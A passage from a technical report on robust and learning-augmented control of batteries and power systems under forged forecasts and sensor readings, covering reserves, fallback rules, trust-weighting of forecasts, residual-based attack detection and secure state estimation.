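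If at most five of the 24 hours can be wrong, the fixed plan's reserve falls from 9.6 to 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, and the battery can now follow the plan safely. With feedback, the five-hour limit makes almost no difference. Five false hours in a row can push the charge 0.642 from its planned path, compared with 0.647 if every hour is false. Most operators who can measure the charge would therefore gain little from estimating how many hours an attacker can reach.

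Bertsimas and Sim also bound the chance of a breach when more than Γ quantities are wrong. If n errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of breaking a given limit is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With a budget of five hours out of 24, this bound is 59%, far above the true chance of about 4% when the errors are spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4. To lower the bound to 1%, the operator would need a budget of about 15 hours and a reserve of 5.9.

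None of these probabilities apply to an attacker, who can make every error point in the same direction. If the attacker can forge all 24 hours, the reserve of 2.0 runs out after five hours and the sixth can break the limit. A small budget is only justified if something prevents the attacker from forging more hours, such as separate suppliers for different parts of the forecast.

### What reserves have cost in practice

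A reserve costs very little when the system seldom needs the reserved capacity. *Optimal Electric Bus Depot Charging* (Widmer, Pinter and colleagues, 2026) planned overnight and daytime charging for four Swiss depots with 7 to 35 buses. The plans required each bus to finish its trips even if it used 10% more energy than forecast all day. This reserve added less than 0.1% to the total electricity cost, while optimised charging saved 25% to 60% compared with charging every bus on arrival.

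This was a fixed plan, the type that did worst in the battery example. But the buses had energy to spare on many trips, so the extra requirement often changed nothing. At the smallest depot, a bus uses about 230 kWh a day, and covering a 10% error takes only 23 kWh. The cost rose faster at the largest depot, though it stayed small.

Holding back capacity costs much more when that capacity earns money. Brändle and Hug (2026), in *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties*, simulated six months of a 10 MWh battery in Germany that trades electricity and earns money for holding energy ready to stabilise the grid. The battery's measured charge was uncertain; in lithium iron phosphate batteries, this measurement can be wrong by 20% of capacity or more. They counted a shortfall whenever the battery could not have delivered the full reserve it was committed to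 provide.

| Margin on the charge limits | Net revenue (thousand euros) | Hours with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 842.7 | 92.7% |
| Fixed, 16% of capacity | 573.0 | 0% |
| Adjusted after each hour | 648.4 | 3.8% |
| Planned together with the battery's actions | 786.0 | 1.9% |

The fixed margin reduced revenue by 32%, and the planned one by 7%. The reading is more accurate when the battery is nearly full or nearly empty, so the controller that plans its margin sometimes brings the battery to those levels on purpose and can then use a smaller margin. These reductions probably overstate how much revenue reliability costs, because the revenue without a margin includes payment for reserves the battery couldn't have delivered, with no penalty deducted. Brändle and Hug tuned the adjustable margins by simulation and do not prove that they are large enough. Only a fixed margin at least as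 large as the worst reading error comes with a guarantee.

Their results also matter for false forecasts, because the tube relies on an accurate charge reading. By an original calculation, a reading that may be wrong by ε adds ε to the tube's charge reserve. If the example battery's reading were wrong by 20% of its range of 16, it would need an extra 3.2 in reserve, five times the reserve needed for the forecast errors.

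In other cases, robust planning reduced the cost, because breaches were expensive to repair. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) compares the costs of energy plans including the power bought to fill any gaps, and the robust plans cost over 1.1% less than the face-value one. In *Class-Based Smart Charging Control for Electric Vehicles* (2026), planning for errors of up to 50% cut the median cost of delivered energy from 0.065 to 0.027 euros per kWh, by buying energy more cautiously. That figure doesn't account for service quality, which the paper describes as acceptable at least for errors of up to 20%.

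A reserve can also arise by accident. The operator of the microgrid in *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch* (2025) requires the battery to hold a certain charge at the end of each planning window. Stricter requirements lowered the standard controller's yearly costs under imperfect forecasts, although they raised them under perfect ones. The battery had more energy left when demand exceeded the forecast, which avoided peaks in grid imports and the resulting fees. *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty* found, however, that an excessive buffer of charged batteries raised the total cost, although a small one eliminated shortfalls.

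All of these studies tested ordinary errors or simulated noise. An attacker would aim for the limit with the least reserve, so shortfalls could be worse under attack than those measured. A reserve would cost the same on days without an attack.

### When the error is larger than the assumed set

If the forecast is wrong by up to 0.8 an hour instead of 0.4, the deviation can reach 1.3, and the charge can break its limit by about 0.65. A single error of 5 could break it by 4.6. Once the errors are back within 0.4, the part of the deviation outside the tube shrinks by 62% every hour, as long as the battery has enough power for the larger corrections.

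The optimisation may fail sooner. When the measured charge is already outside a hard limit, no plan can satisfy that limit, so the solver returns no action. Enlarging the assumed set to prevent this quickly becomes impractical. With a gain of 0.618, a set that covers errors of 5 in every hour needs a charge reserve of 8.1, which is more than the battery has. Tongxin Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, makes the same objection to robust methods in general, arguing that simple error sets are too conservative when large errors are rare. A set estimated from data may also be too small, so the guarantee in *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) holds only with a stated probability.

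Soft constraints solve the problem of the missing action by letting the controller plan to break a limit and adding a penalty to the objective when it does, so the optimisation always has a solution. In the two-hour battery, the safe discharge was 1.5 and the cheapest was 2.0. A penalty proportional to the breach keeps the discharge at 1.5 if the penalty is at least 2.5 per unit. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the controller discharges 1.8. A penalty on the square of the breach always allows some breach, however heavily the operator weights it.

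A sufficiently high proportional penalty therefore gives the same plan as a hard limit whenever some plan can satisfy that limit, so it preserves the tube's guarantee for errors within the assumed set. For larger errors, the controller is still guaranteed to find an action, but the size of the breach is not bounded. The penalty applies only to breaches that the controller can foresee. *Energy system device sizing under closed-loop operation with imperfect forecasts* (2026) found this with a heat store. Changing the penalty traded heating shortfalls against cost, but a controller that ignored forecast error still had too little flexibility whenever it planned for the store to be full or empty.

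A fallback controller can keep the limits without trusting the forecast at all, if the operator knows the range of the true series. True demand for the example battery is always between 12 and 18. To keep the charge within 8 of half full an hour later, whatever demand turns out to be, the discharge must satisfy

charge + 10 ≤ discharge ≤ charge + 20.

The controller can plan on its forecast as usual and change the planned discharge only when it falls outside this range. At every permitted charge, part of the range lies between 0 and 20, so a safe action always exists. This guarantee is proven for any forgery. Tongxin Li's method for handling untrusted predictions assumes a safe set of this kind.

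The guarantee covers the limits on charge and power but provides little information about cost. Suppose the attacker makes every forecast 20 while true demand is 15. Without the fallback rule, the charge settles 8.1 below half full, just past the limit. With the rule, it settles 5 below half full, but the battery's hourly cost is 250, compared with the lowest possible cost of 225.

*Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in a simulated home. An MPC that made no allowance for forecast error broke the comfort limits for 103 hours a year with a good forecast and 1,443 hours with a poor one, though its cost hardly changed. A learned controller with a guard based on the measured temperature was essentially unaffected by the poor forecast. Removing the guard cut running costs by about 8% but increased the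 time outside the comfort limits from 104 to 877 hours a year.

The fallback rule works for the example battery because the battery's charge range of 16 is larger than the 6 by which demand can vary within an hour. If the charge had to stay within 2 of half full, no discharge would be safe for every possible demand, and the battery could stay within its limits only with a forecast known to be nearly correct.

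## Re-optimising when the size of the error is unknown

For a battery without limits, a controller can compute the face-value plan without knowing the error bound δ, and no other fixed plan has a lower worst-case regret, whatever δ is. But without δ the controller has no guarantee, because re-solving each hour only keeps the regret below 2.618δ², which has no limit if δ could be anything. Ignoring the forecast gives a limit but raises the cost on every ordinary day. Most methods for an unknown δ fall between these two approaches and are judged by the competitive ratio, the worst-case ratio of a method's cost to the lowest possible cost.

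### Two promises

Tongxin Li and colleagues, whose 2021 paper supplied the formula for re-solving, borrowed two terms from the study of online algorithms. A controller's consistency is its competitive ratio when the forecast is exactly right. Its robustness is the highest ratio that any forecast can cause. Re-solving with the forecast taken at face value has a consistency of 1, the best possible, but its robustness is unbounded. For the battery, ignoring the forecast gives 3.618 on both measures.

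Good consistency and robustness are easy to achieve if nothing else is required. Li and colleagues show this with a controller that follows the forecast until the accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores it permanently. If the threshold is tiny, the consistency is 1 and the robustness is almost as good as that of the best controller without a forecast. But real forecasts are never exact, so this controller would stop using nearly all of them within hours. A useful guarantee also has to cover forecasts of middling quality.

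Some simpler problems have a known trade-off between consistency and robustness. In the ski-rental problem, a skier decides each day whether to rent again or buy, without knowing how long the season will last. One rule has a consistency of 1 + c and a robustness of 1 + 1/c, where the skier chooses c between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues leave the equivalent trade-off for linear quadratic control as an open question.

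### Weighting the forecast

Their main proposal, λ-confident control, multiplies the forecast by a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. For the battery, the discharge becomes

u(t) = 0.618 × [x(t) + λ × (Ŝ(t) + 0.382 Ŝ(t+1) + 0.382² Ŝ(t+2) + …)].

With λ = 1 the controller re-solves at face value, and with λ = 0 it reacts only to its measured charge. In both cases it still corrects for past errors, because x(t) keeps its full weight.

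The regret is the same total of squared weighted sums as before, with S − λŜ in place of the forecast error. Since S − λŜ equals (1 − λ)S − λ(Ŝ − S), the regret comes from the demand that the controller ignores, (1 − λ)S, and the forecast error that it still acts on, λ(Ŝ − S).

Li and colleagues bound the combined effect using the fact that (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b². For a general linear system, this gives

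competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ × [λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C].

Here ε is the forecast error, weighted as above, and OPT is the lowest possible cost. H and C depend only on the system. For the battery, the bound with the best constants is 1 + 2 × [λ²r + 2.618(1 − λ)²], where r is the regret under full trust divided by OPT.

The factor of 2 is needed only when the errors are related to demand. If they are unrelated, the ratio is 1 + λ²r + 2.618(1 − λ)², which gives the figures below.

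| Trust λ | Forecast exactly right | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 4.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.74 | 7.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Best choice for the column | 1.00 (λ = 1) | 1.72 (λ = 0.72) | 3.07 (λ = 0.21) |

Trusting a correct forecast slightly less than fully adds little loss, because the loss grows with the square of 1 − λ. But no fixed λ above 0 gives finite robustness by itself. The paper adds an alternative bound for very wrong forecasts, but it grows with the size of the forecast values. A forger who can send arbitrarily large numbers can therefore make the ratio arbitrarily high, so the guarantee depends on someone rejecting absurd values first.

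### Learning the weight

The best λ depends on r, which is unknown in advance. However, the controller can calculate each true demand value an hour late from its own charge. At every step, the self-tuning version of the method uses these values to pick the λ that would have given the lowest regret so far, which amounts to fitting past demand as a multiple of past forecasts.

Li and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio is then at most

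1 + 2‖H‖ × ε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation.

The middle part levels off as the error grows, whereas the bound for a fixed λ keeps rising. The last part is the square of the total variation in the true and forecast series, divided by OPT and multiplied by an unstated constant. The paper measures variation by comparing values at every time lag, so variation is small for a nearly constant series but large for one with a daily cycle. If demand swings between 12 and 18 each day, the last part is about 27 after 120 hours, before multiplying by the constant, and keeps growing in proportion to the horizon. The bound is therefore of no practical use for ordinary electricity demand. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not tight when variation is high.

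Their experiments went better than this suggests:

- A robot followed an unknown looping path, with forecasts of where the path would go next. The trust parameter settled down at every error level they tried, and the cost stayed close to that of the best fixed λ.
- A charging station used batteries as a buffer between the grid and arriving electric cars. The batteries follow almost the same equation as the running example. On both a synthetic arrival pattern and one day of real charging records, self-tuning did nearly as well as choosing the best of several fixed values afterwards.
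- A cart balanced a pole, which is a nonlinear task, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. Self-tuning was close to the best method for small errors and among the best for large ones.

The robot's path repeats, so its variation grows with time, as a daily cycle's does, but the method still worked. The cart's disturbance was a constant force, which has no variation. The forecast errors were random in all three tests. For the robot and the charging station, Li and colleagues reported the worst result from several random draws, which is a harsher test than taking the average but much milder than using errors designed to do damage.

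### Mixing inside the optimisation

Ignoring the forecast in λ-confident control means assuming that future demand is zero. For a battery that serves a steady demand of 15, this costs 814 an hour when the lowest possible cost is 225, so no operator would do it. Planning on the usual value of 15 is a much better fallback. If true demand always lies between 12 and 18, its regret is at most 23.6 an hour, however the forecast is corrupted.

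Learning-Augmented Control, the method that Tongxin Li proposed in July 2025, allows such nominal values. Each hour the controller mixes the two series,

planning series = λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × nominal values,

and gives the result to an ordinary MPC solver. This extends the idea to nonlinear systems, to hard limits and to forecasts that change every hour.

The controller also learns λ differently. A forecast issued now covers the next k hours, so its error is not fully known until k hours later. The controller therefore takes the λ that it used k hours ago, checks how the planning error from that hour would have changed with a slightly different λ, and moves in the better direction:

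λ(t) = λ(t−k) − β × (slope of the squared planning error at t−k),

cut off at 0 and 1. The learning rate β sets the size of the move. Because each value builds on the one k hours earlier, the controller is in effect running k separate learners that take turns.

Suppose the window is one hour and, every hour, the nominal demand is 15, the forecast is 19 and the truth is 16. The best λ is 0.25, because 16 is a quarter of the way from 15 to 19. Starting from full trust with β = 0.05, the rule moves λ to 0, then 0.4, 0.16 and 0.30, and it settles at 0.25. But if every gap doubles, so that the forecast is 23 and the truth is 17, the same learning rate makes λ jump between 0 and 1 forever. To set β properly, the controller needs some idea of how large errors can be. The proof assumes a known range that contains all true, forecast and nominal values, which limits the size of the errors.

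### What the theorem promises

Li's main theorem bounds the competitive ratio by (1 + √ζ)², where ζ is a constant times the sum of three terms, divided by the lowest possible cost. The first term covers demand beyond the planning window and shrinks quickly as the window grows. The second covers the error that remains with the best fixed λ. The third comes from having to learn λ and grows with the square root of the horizon. The lowest possible cost usually grows in proportion to the horizon, so the third term's contribution to ζ shrinks as the horizon grows. If the window also lengthens slowly with the horizon, the ratio approaches 1 for perfect forecasts and stays bounded for bad ones. The bound no longer depends on variation, which is an advance for demand with a daily cycle.

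The constants in the bound are large. In an original calculation for the battery, with demand between 12 and 18 and a five-hour window, the bound on the competitive ratio is about 13 after 120 hours, even if every forecast is perfect. It would take more than 100,000 years of hourly operation to fall to 1.1. A controller that always plans on a demand of 15 has a competitive ratio of at most 1.16 from the start. The theorem describes the method's long-run behaviour, but an operator couldn't use it as a certificate.

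There is also a mistake in the error term. Let E be the total squared error of the forecast and N that of the nominal values. The proof gives the error that remains with the best mix as exactly

E × N / (E + N).

Suppose the truth is 16, the nominal value 15 and the forecast 14. The squared errors are 4 for the forecast and 1 for the nominal value, so the formula gives 0.8 for the best mix. But every mix of 14 and 15 is at least 1 away from 16, so the squared error can't be less than 1. The formula is right when the two errors are uncorrelated. When they have the same sign, mixing doesn't help, and the controller does best with whichever series is closer to the truth. An attacker who knows the nominal values would choose such errors.

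Doubling the error term is enough to correct the main theorem, because the smaller of E and N is never more than twice E × N / (E + N).

### The claim of a tight bound

For linear systems with quadratic costs, Li gives a sharper upper bound and a matching lower bound, but both have problems. Li concludes from these bounds that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

The upper bound uses the best mix over all values of λ, including those outside the range from 0 to 1. In the example with 14, 15 and 16, it gives a remaining error of 0, because λ = −1 would turn the forecast of 14 into the correct 16. But the controller can't choose λ = −1. Doubling the remaining error doesn't fix the bound, because the result is still 0. If the battery's nominal demand is zero and the forecast is always the exact negative of the truth, the claimed ratio approaches 1 over a long horizon, but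 a controller that correctly learned to ignore this forecast would still have 3.618 times the lowest cost.

The lower bound is supposed to hold for any policy, but its proof starts from the cost formula for a fixed mix, so it could only rule out better mixes. The proof also assumes that a nonzero forecast error always produces a wrong action. For the battery, suppose every new forecast is too high by 0.382 for the coming hour and too low by 1 for the hour after. The second error has 0.382 times the weight of the first, so the two cancel. Each discharge is right and the regret is zero, although every forecast is wrong. Some version of the lower bound may hold for the worst error of a given size, but this proof doesn't establish it.

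### Assumptions about limits and measurements

The theorem requires the controller to observe the true values, without noise, after the delay. The battery meets this condition for demand if its charge reading is accurate. The condition fails for a forged price, and for an attacker who can also falsify the records the controller learns from. Li names noisy or partial feedback as future work.

The assumption about limits has two parts. The first, that a safe action always exists, is reasonable. The second is more demanding, because it requires any action that keeps the limits for one admissible value of the uncertain quantity to keep them for all admissible values. The battery violates this second part. From a charge of 8, its upper limit, a discharge of 12 is fine if demand is 12 but breaks the limit if demand is 18. If the operator adds the fallback rule described earlier to the optimisation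 as a constraint, the assumption holds and mixing can't cause a breach.

Li also notes that a fixed λ may fail to stabilise a system even if both extremes would stabilise it. This is one reason to let λ change over time, although the theorem bounds only the total cost and doesn't show that the state settles.

### Experiments under attack

The first test repeated the robot-tracking task over 200 steps with a five-step window. As the forecast error grew, plain MPC's control cost rose rapidly, while the learning controller's cost stayed close to that of a controller that ignores the forecast.

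A second test added an attack during the middle third of the run, when two out of every five forecasts contained an error vector of length 4. Forecasts were perfect before the attack. Plain MPC became unstable. The learning controller reduced its trust almost to zero during the attack and finished with the lowest total cost of the four methods.

The errors Li calls adversarial were random vectors scaled to a fixed length, so their direction was not chosen to do damage. The timing also suited the method, because it gave the learners the easiest pattern to learn. With a delay of five steps, each of the five learners handles every fifth step. The attack also repeated every five steps, so two learners received only corrupted forecasts and the other three received only correct ones.

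In the last test, on a nonlinear model of a robot arm, the learning controller had lower cost spikes than the alternatives. The theorem doesn't apply here. The arm had to stay within 0.2 of its target, so the admissible disturbances could differ by at most 0.4, but the attack made at least one value in each corrupted forecast wrong by about 1.8.

### An attacker who waits

An attacker can exploit any method that learns trust from past accuracy by sending accurate data until an error would do damage. Suppose the battery starts half full, true demand is 12, the nominal value is 15, and the controller fully trusts a source that has been right for days. The source then reports 18 for all the coming hours. In the first hour the battery discharges 6 too much. In the second hour the controller partly corrects for this, but the charge still falls to 8.3 below half full, past the limit of 8. If the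 controller uses a five-hour window, it has not yet changed λ by then.

Learning faster wouldn't have prevented the first mistake, and the delay makes four more unavoidable. Each hour of this forgery adds about 93 to the cost, compared with about 24 if the controller had planned on 15. Over five hours that is about 470, or less than 3% of the lowest possible cost for 120 hours. Such an attack barely changes the competitive ratio, which averages over the whole period. If the critical hour is critical because of a limit, only a rule that doesn't rely on trust, such as the fallback rule, can protect it.

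How λ then changes depends on the learning rate. With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, five hours of forged forecasts send λ straight from 1 to 0, and five honest hours return it to 1. An attacker can exploit this by alternating five forged hours with five honest ones. Because of the delay, the controller then trusts every forged forecast and ignores every honest one. Its regret averages about 58 an hour, which is worse than if it trusted every forecast (47) or none (24).

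The theorem rules out this outcome over long periods, but only if the learning rate is small enough for the proof to hold. For the battery over 120 hours, that rate is about 0.0005. At that rate, λ would take about 140 hours of uninterrupted forgery to fall from 1 to 0, which is longer than the whole 120-hour period.

A different weakness of the self-tuning rule is that it weighs all of history equally, so a long accurate record slows the fall in λ when a source becomes unreliable. If a source spends 100 hours correctly reporting how far demand is from its usual value of 15, then starts reporting the opposite of every deviation, λ is still 0.82 after 10 hours of reversed reports and takes 100 hours to reach zero. In Learning-Augmented Control, λ can't go above 1, so further accuracy has no effect once λ reaches 1.

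Capping λ below 1 limits the damage from the first attack. With a cap of 0.5, the forged forecast of 18 adds about 53 an hour instead of 93. However, the cap causes a regret of up to 5.9 an hour when the forecast is genuine and demand is far from its usual value. Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on how often the operator expects an attack, which cannot be estimated from past accuracy.

### Competing with someone who knew the error size

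A decision that must be made once offers no chance to learn. Kurtz and van Parys (2026) consider this case in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, focusing on what they call wild predictions, which are usually accurate but have provable error bounds far too wide to plan with. Many machine-learning forecasts fit this description.

The benchmark is a planner who knows the size of the error but not the error itself, and who chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case cost for errors up to that size. The adversarial regret of any other decision is the difference between its worst-case cost and the planner's. The aim is to find a single decision that keeps this difference small for all error sizes.

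In the earlier one-hour battery example, the forecast is 10 and may be wrong by up to 3. The table adds the new method's plan to the two already compared.

| Plan | Discharge | Cost if demand is 7 | Cost if demand is 10 | Cost if demand is 13 | Largest adversarial regret | Largest ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 5 | 29 | 50 | 89 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| All error sizes at once | 5.75 | 34.6 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
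| Lowest worst-case cost for errors up to 3 | 6.5 | 42.5 | 54.5 | 84.5 | 4.5 | 18 |

Discharging 5.75 costs at most 1.1 more than the informed planner's worst case, whether the error is tiny or as large as 3. Each of the other two plans is optimal at one of these extremes but loses 4.5 at the other.

The operator can also ask for a small gap in percentage terms, even without an upper limit on the error. If the one-hour battery discharges 7, its worst-case cost is at most 16% above the informed planner's for any error size. An absolute guarantee over the same unlimited range would require a discharge of 10, which doubles the cost when the forecast is right. Kurtz and van Parys leave this choice to the user, through a function that sets how fast the permitted gap may grow with the error. They guarantee that no other decision has a smaller gap, but not that the gap will be small.

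### How it compares with robust and regret methods

A standard robust plan is guaranteed only for errors up to the size the operator assumed. Kurtz and van Parys tested such plans on a minimum knapsack problem, which involves choosing quantities of 50 items with uncertain costs to reach a required total. The robust plans with the best balance of average and worst-case cost assumed very small errors. No test case fell within those assumed errors, so the guarantee never applied. On normally distributed costs, most settings of the new method gave a better balance than robust and regret methods. However, these costs varied at random and were not chosen by an attacker.

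They object to ordinary regret because minimising it can produce plans more optimistic than the forecast. In their example, a company places a hub among customers whose locations it knows only roughly. The hub location with the lowest worst-case regret had a higher worst-case cost, at every error size, than the one chosen by taking the estimated customer locations at face value.

The battery example can reproduce this. If the operator knows independently that demand can't exceed 11, demand must lie between 7 and 11. The plan with the lowest worst-case regret then discharges 4.5, while the plan that takes the data at face value discharges 5. When demand is 11, the regret plan costs 62.5 and the face-value plan costs 61. But the regret plan reduces the largest ordinary regret from 4.5 to 2, because it would do much better if demand were 7. Its optimism is a fault if the operator cares more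 about the largest bill than about staying close to the original cost.

Without limits or side information, the face-value plan already serves the second aim, whatever the size of the error. The new method is useful when the operator cares about worst-case bills, because the best plan then depends on the size of the error.

### From one decision to many

In repeated control, a 120-hour plan fixed in advance is still a single decision, so the definition of adversarial regret applies to it unchanged. Some of the paper's shortcuts don't apply, because they assume that the cost is linear or concave in the uncertain quantity, and the battery's cost curves upwards as demand moves in either direction. The operator can still check each error size on a grid, which Kurtz and van Parys prove is accurate enough if the grid is fine.

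It is harder to give a guarantee for a controller that re-solves every hour. The controller could apply the method to each new problem, but the hourly guarantees wouldn't combine into a guarantee for the whole period, because each action changes the later problems. The method also can't use the errors that the battery's charge reveals.

Applying the idea to the rule is more promising than applying it to the actions. The best feedback gain K for the battery depended on how large the attack was relative to ordinary forecast noise. In a calculation made for this report, a gain of 0.9 comes close to the best for every size of attack. Its penalty, measured by departures from the plan, is 13% above the minimum without an attack, 12% above it when the attack is much larger than the noise, and closer to the minimum for sizes in between. The usual gain of 0.618 is optimal without an attack, but its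 penalty is up to 81% above the minimum under a large one. The H-infinity gain of 1 has a penalty 24% above the minimum when there is no attack. An operator who can estimate the attack's size should use the gain designed for it, but one who can't could use 0.9 and stay within 13% of the minimum penalty.

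## Finding the corrupted data and planning without them

The defences described so far treat every value in the received series as suspect. But an attacker may reach only one meter, one data feed or a few hours, and the controller can then use the untouched data to locate the error. Checking data against the physics of a system can also work where authentication fails, such as against an authorised insider. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) cites an attack of this kind from 2000, in which an insider took over controllers in the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Queensland, and released a million litres of sewage into a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel.

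### Residuals and thresholds

A residual is the difference between a reported value and the value that a model of the system implies. The battery's charge reveals true demand an hour late, so the operator can compute

residual(t) = Ŝ(t) − [x(t+1) − x(t) + u(t)].

If the charge meter is accurate, the residual equals the forecast error. Uncorrupted forecasts also have errors, so the operator needs a threshold above which a residual triggers an alarm.

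Suppose ordinary errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.46, which matches the earlier error of size 5 over 120 hours. After an alarm, the operator ignores the forecast for a day and plans for the usual demand of 15, while true demand cycles between 12 and 18. The table gives original calculations for a controller that re-solves every hour.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Extra cost of false alarms, per hour | Largest regret from undetected errors, per hour |
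|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (2 standard deviations) | 22 hours | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (3 standard deviations) | 15 days | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.8 (4 standard deviations) | 1.8 years | 0.02 | 8.7 |

The last column comes from substituting the threshold for h in the earlier bound of 2.618h² per hour. So a residual test gives an error bound even when the operator knows nothing about the attacker. *On Attack Detection and Identification for the Cyber-Physical System* (2022) connects detection to limited harm for linear systems in general. If every sufficiently harmful attack pushes the output past the threshold, then an attack that keeps the output below it can do only limited harm. The paper also identifies systems with no such limit, where an attack can grow arbitrarily large while the output hardly changes.

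Staying just under the threshold is harder than it looks from the table, because the attacker has to know true demand in advance. An attacker who adds 0.9 to an honest forecast will exceed a threshold of 1.4 in about one hour out of six, when the forecast's ordinary error is in the same direction and large enough.

Adding up residuals makes it even harder for an attacker to hide errors. Over 24 hours, independent ordinary errors have a total with a standard deviation of 2.2. An alarm set at three times that figure would catch any constant error above 0.28 an hour. The attacker could alternate between positive and negative errors to keep the total near zero, but the battery would then lose only a fifth as much as it does from errors of the same size in one direction. However, uncorrupted forecasts often run too high or too low for hours, so a test on totals gives more false alarms than this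 calculation implies.

The operator also has to keep old forecasts and check every value in them. If the operator receives a new forecast every hour but tests only the next hour's value, an attacker can forge the later values and correct each one just before it is tested. All the residuals are then ordinary, even though the controller has planned on false data throughout.

When an operator sends encrypted data to an outside computing service, the service can't read the residual. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) changes the encryption so that only the residual can be read without the secret key.

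### Outvoting a false meter

All these tests trust the charge meter. If it may be false as well, the operator needs other meters to compare it with.

Suppose three accurate meters read the same battery, the true charge is 5, and an attacker makes one meter show 8. The readings are 5, 5 and 8. If at most one meter is false, the charge must be 5. If the attacker instead sets two meters to 8, the readings are 5, 8 and 8, and a majority vote picks the wrong value. A cleverer rule wouldn't help, because a battery with a charge of 8 and one false meter could give the same readings, so the operator can tell that at least one meter is false but not which.

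Most systems have several states, and a single sensor may not reveal them all. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system s-sparse observable if it stays observable when any s sensors are removed. They prove that the state can be recovered exactly despite s false sensors if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

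The factor of two comes from comparing two explanations of the same readings. Each may treat up to s sensors as corrupted, so together they treat at most 2s as corrupted. Both explanations accept the readings from the remaining sensors. If those sensors determine the state, the two explanations must agree on it. If they don't, two different states produce the same readings on those sensors, and only the other 2s sensors can distinguish the states. An attacker can then make half of those 2s sensors match one state while the other half match the other, and no one can tell from the data which half is corrupted.

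Recovery is therefore impossible once half the sensors are false. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that, for almost every linear system with p sensors, the number of false sensors that can be corrected reaches its maximum of ⌈p/2 − 1⌉ after as many time steps as the system has states. Further readings never raise that number. The battery has a single state, so watching for more than one time step does not help the operator recover it when two of the three meters are false.

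Unlike nearly every guarantee so far, these results place no limit on the size of the false readings, but they require the set of attacked sensors to stay the same. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) justifies this requirement by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than the estimation. That is plausible for a grid sampled many times a second, but less so for a controller that needs ten hourly readings. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends sparse observability to nonlinear systems.

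*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that exact recovery also requires noiseless readings. With noise, the middle of three readings is still a good estimate if at most one meter is corrupted. It is either an uncorrupted reading or lies between two of them, so if the uncorrupted meters are accurate to within 0.1, the middle reading is too.

### Finding the false sensors quickly

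Checking the condition takes a lot of computation in a large system. To establish that 35 sensors can tolerate any four false ones, an operator would have to remove each of the roughly 23.5 million possible groups of eight sensors and test whether the system is still observable. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings is also NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large system.

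Fawzi and colleagues minimise the total size of the corrections needed to make the readings consistent, rather than the number of false sensors. This makes the problem convex, so computers can solve it quickly. For three meters that read one quantity, the answer is the middle reading.

The shortcut can fail where the exact method works. Suppose the third meter reports three times the charge, perhaps because it uses different units, and the attacker makes it show 24 when the true charge is 5. A charge of 5 requires a correction of 9 to the third meter, while a charge of 8 requires a total correction of only 6, 3 for each of the other two meters, so the shortcut picks 8. Rescaling the third meter solves the problem here, but in a larger system one sensor may respond strongly to some changes and weakly to others, so that no single scale works for all of them.

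Fawzi and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, with 200 runs for each number of attacked sensors. In a randomly generated system with 25 states and 20 sensors, the method recovered the state every time within 15 steps when up to five sensors were false, even though the false values were 20 times as large as the state. The theoretical maximum for 20 sensors is nine false ones. The method needed more steps as the number of false sensors rose.

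The other simulation used a standard model of a power network with five generators and 35 sensors. Within ten steps, the method recovered the state in every run with up to four false sensors, and in over 90% of runs with up to 12. But the simulated attacker was barred from corrupting one particular sensor, which measures the angle of a generator's rotor. The network is not observable without that sensor, so by the strict condition it can't tolerate even one false sensor if the attacker may choose which. Almost every system with 35 sensors can tolerate up to 17 false ones, but this network is an exception because a real network's wiring is far from random.

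The simulations also chose the false sensors and their readings at random. A deliberate attacker would pick the sensors that matter most and make their readings agree with each other, so the success rates are weak evidence about the worst case. Shoukry and Tabuada's own contribution is mainly speed. Their algorithms cut computing time by about a factor of ten, and one updates its estimate as each new measurement arrives.

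### Errors that imitate the truth

A false reading can be detected only if it contradicts other data. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker on a power grid can avoid any contradiction by changing several readings together, so that they match a state the grid could be in. Pasqualetti and colleagues note that such attacks are possible even with limited resources.

Suppose, for example, that one meter reads the charge of battery A, another reads battery B, and a third reads the total. If the attacker adds 3 to both the reading for A and the total, all three readings are consistent with A holding 3 more than it does. To imitate a change, the attacker only has to corrupt the meters that the change would affect, which here are two.

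This arrangement can't identify even a single false meter. If the meters read 5 for A, 4 for B and 12 for the total, A's true charge could be 8, B's could be 7, or the true total could be 9. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove the general rule that there is an attack on k components that no monitor can identify exactly when there is an attack on at most 2k components that no monitor can detect. Three meters on one battery can identify a single false meter, because an attacker would have to falsify all three to imitate a change in charge.

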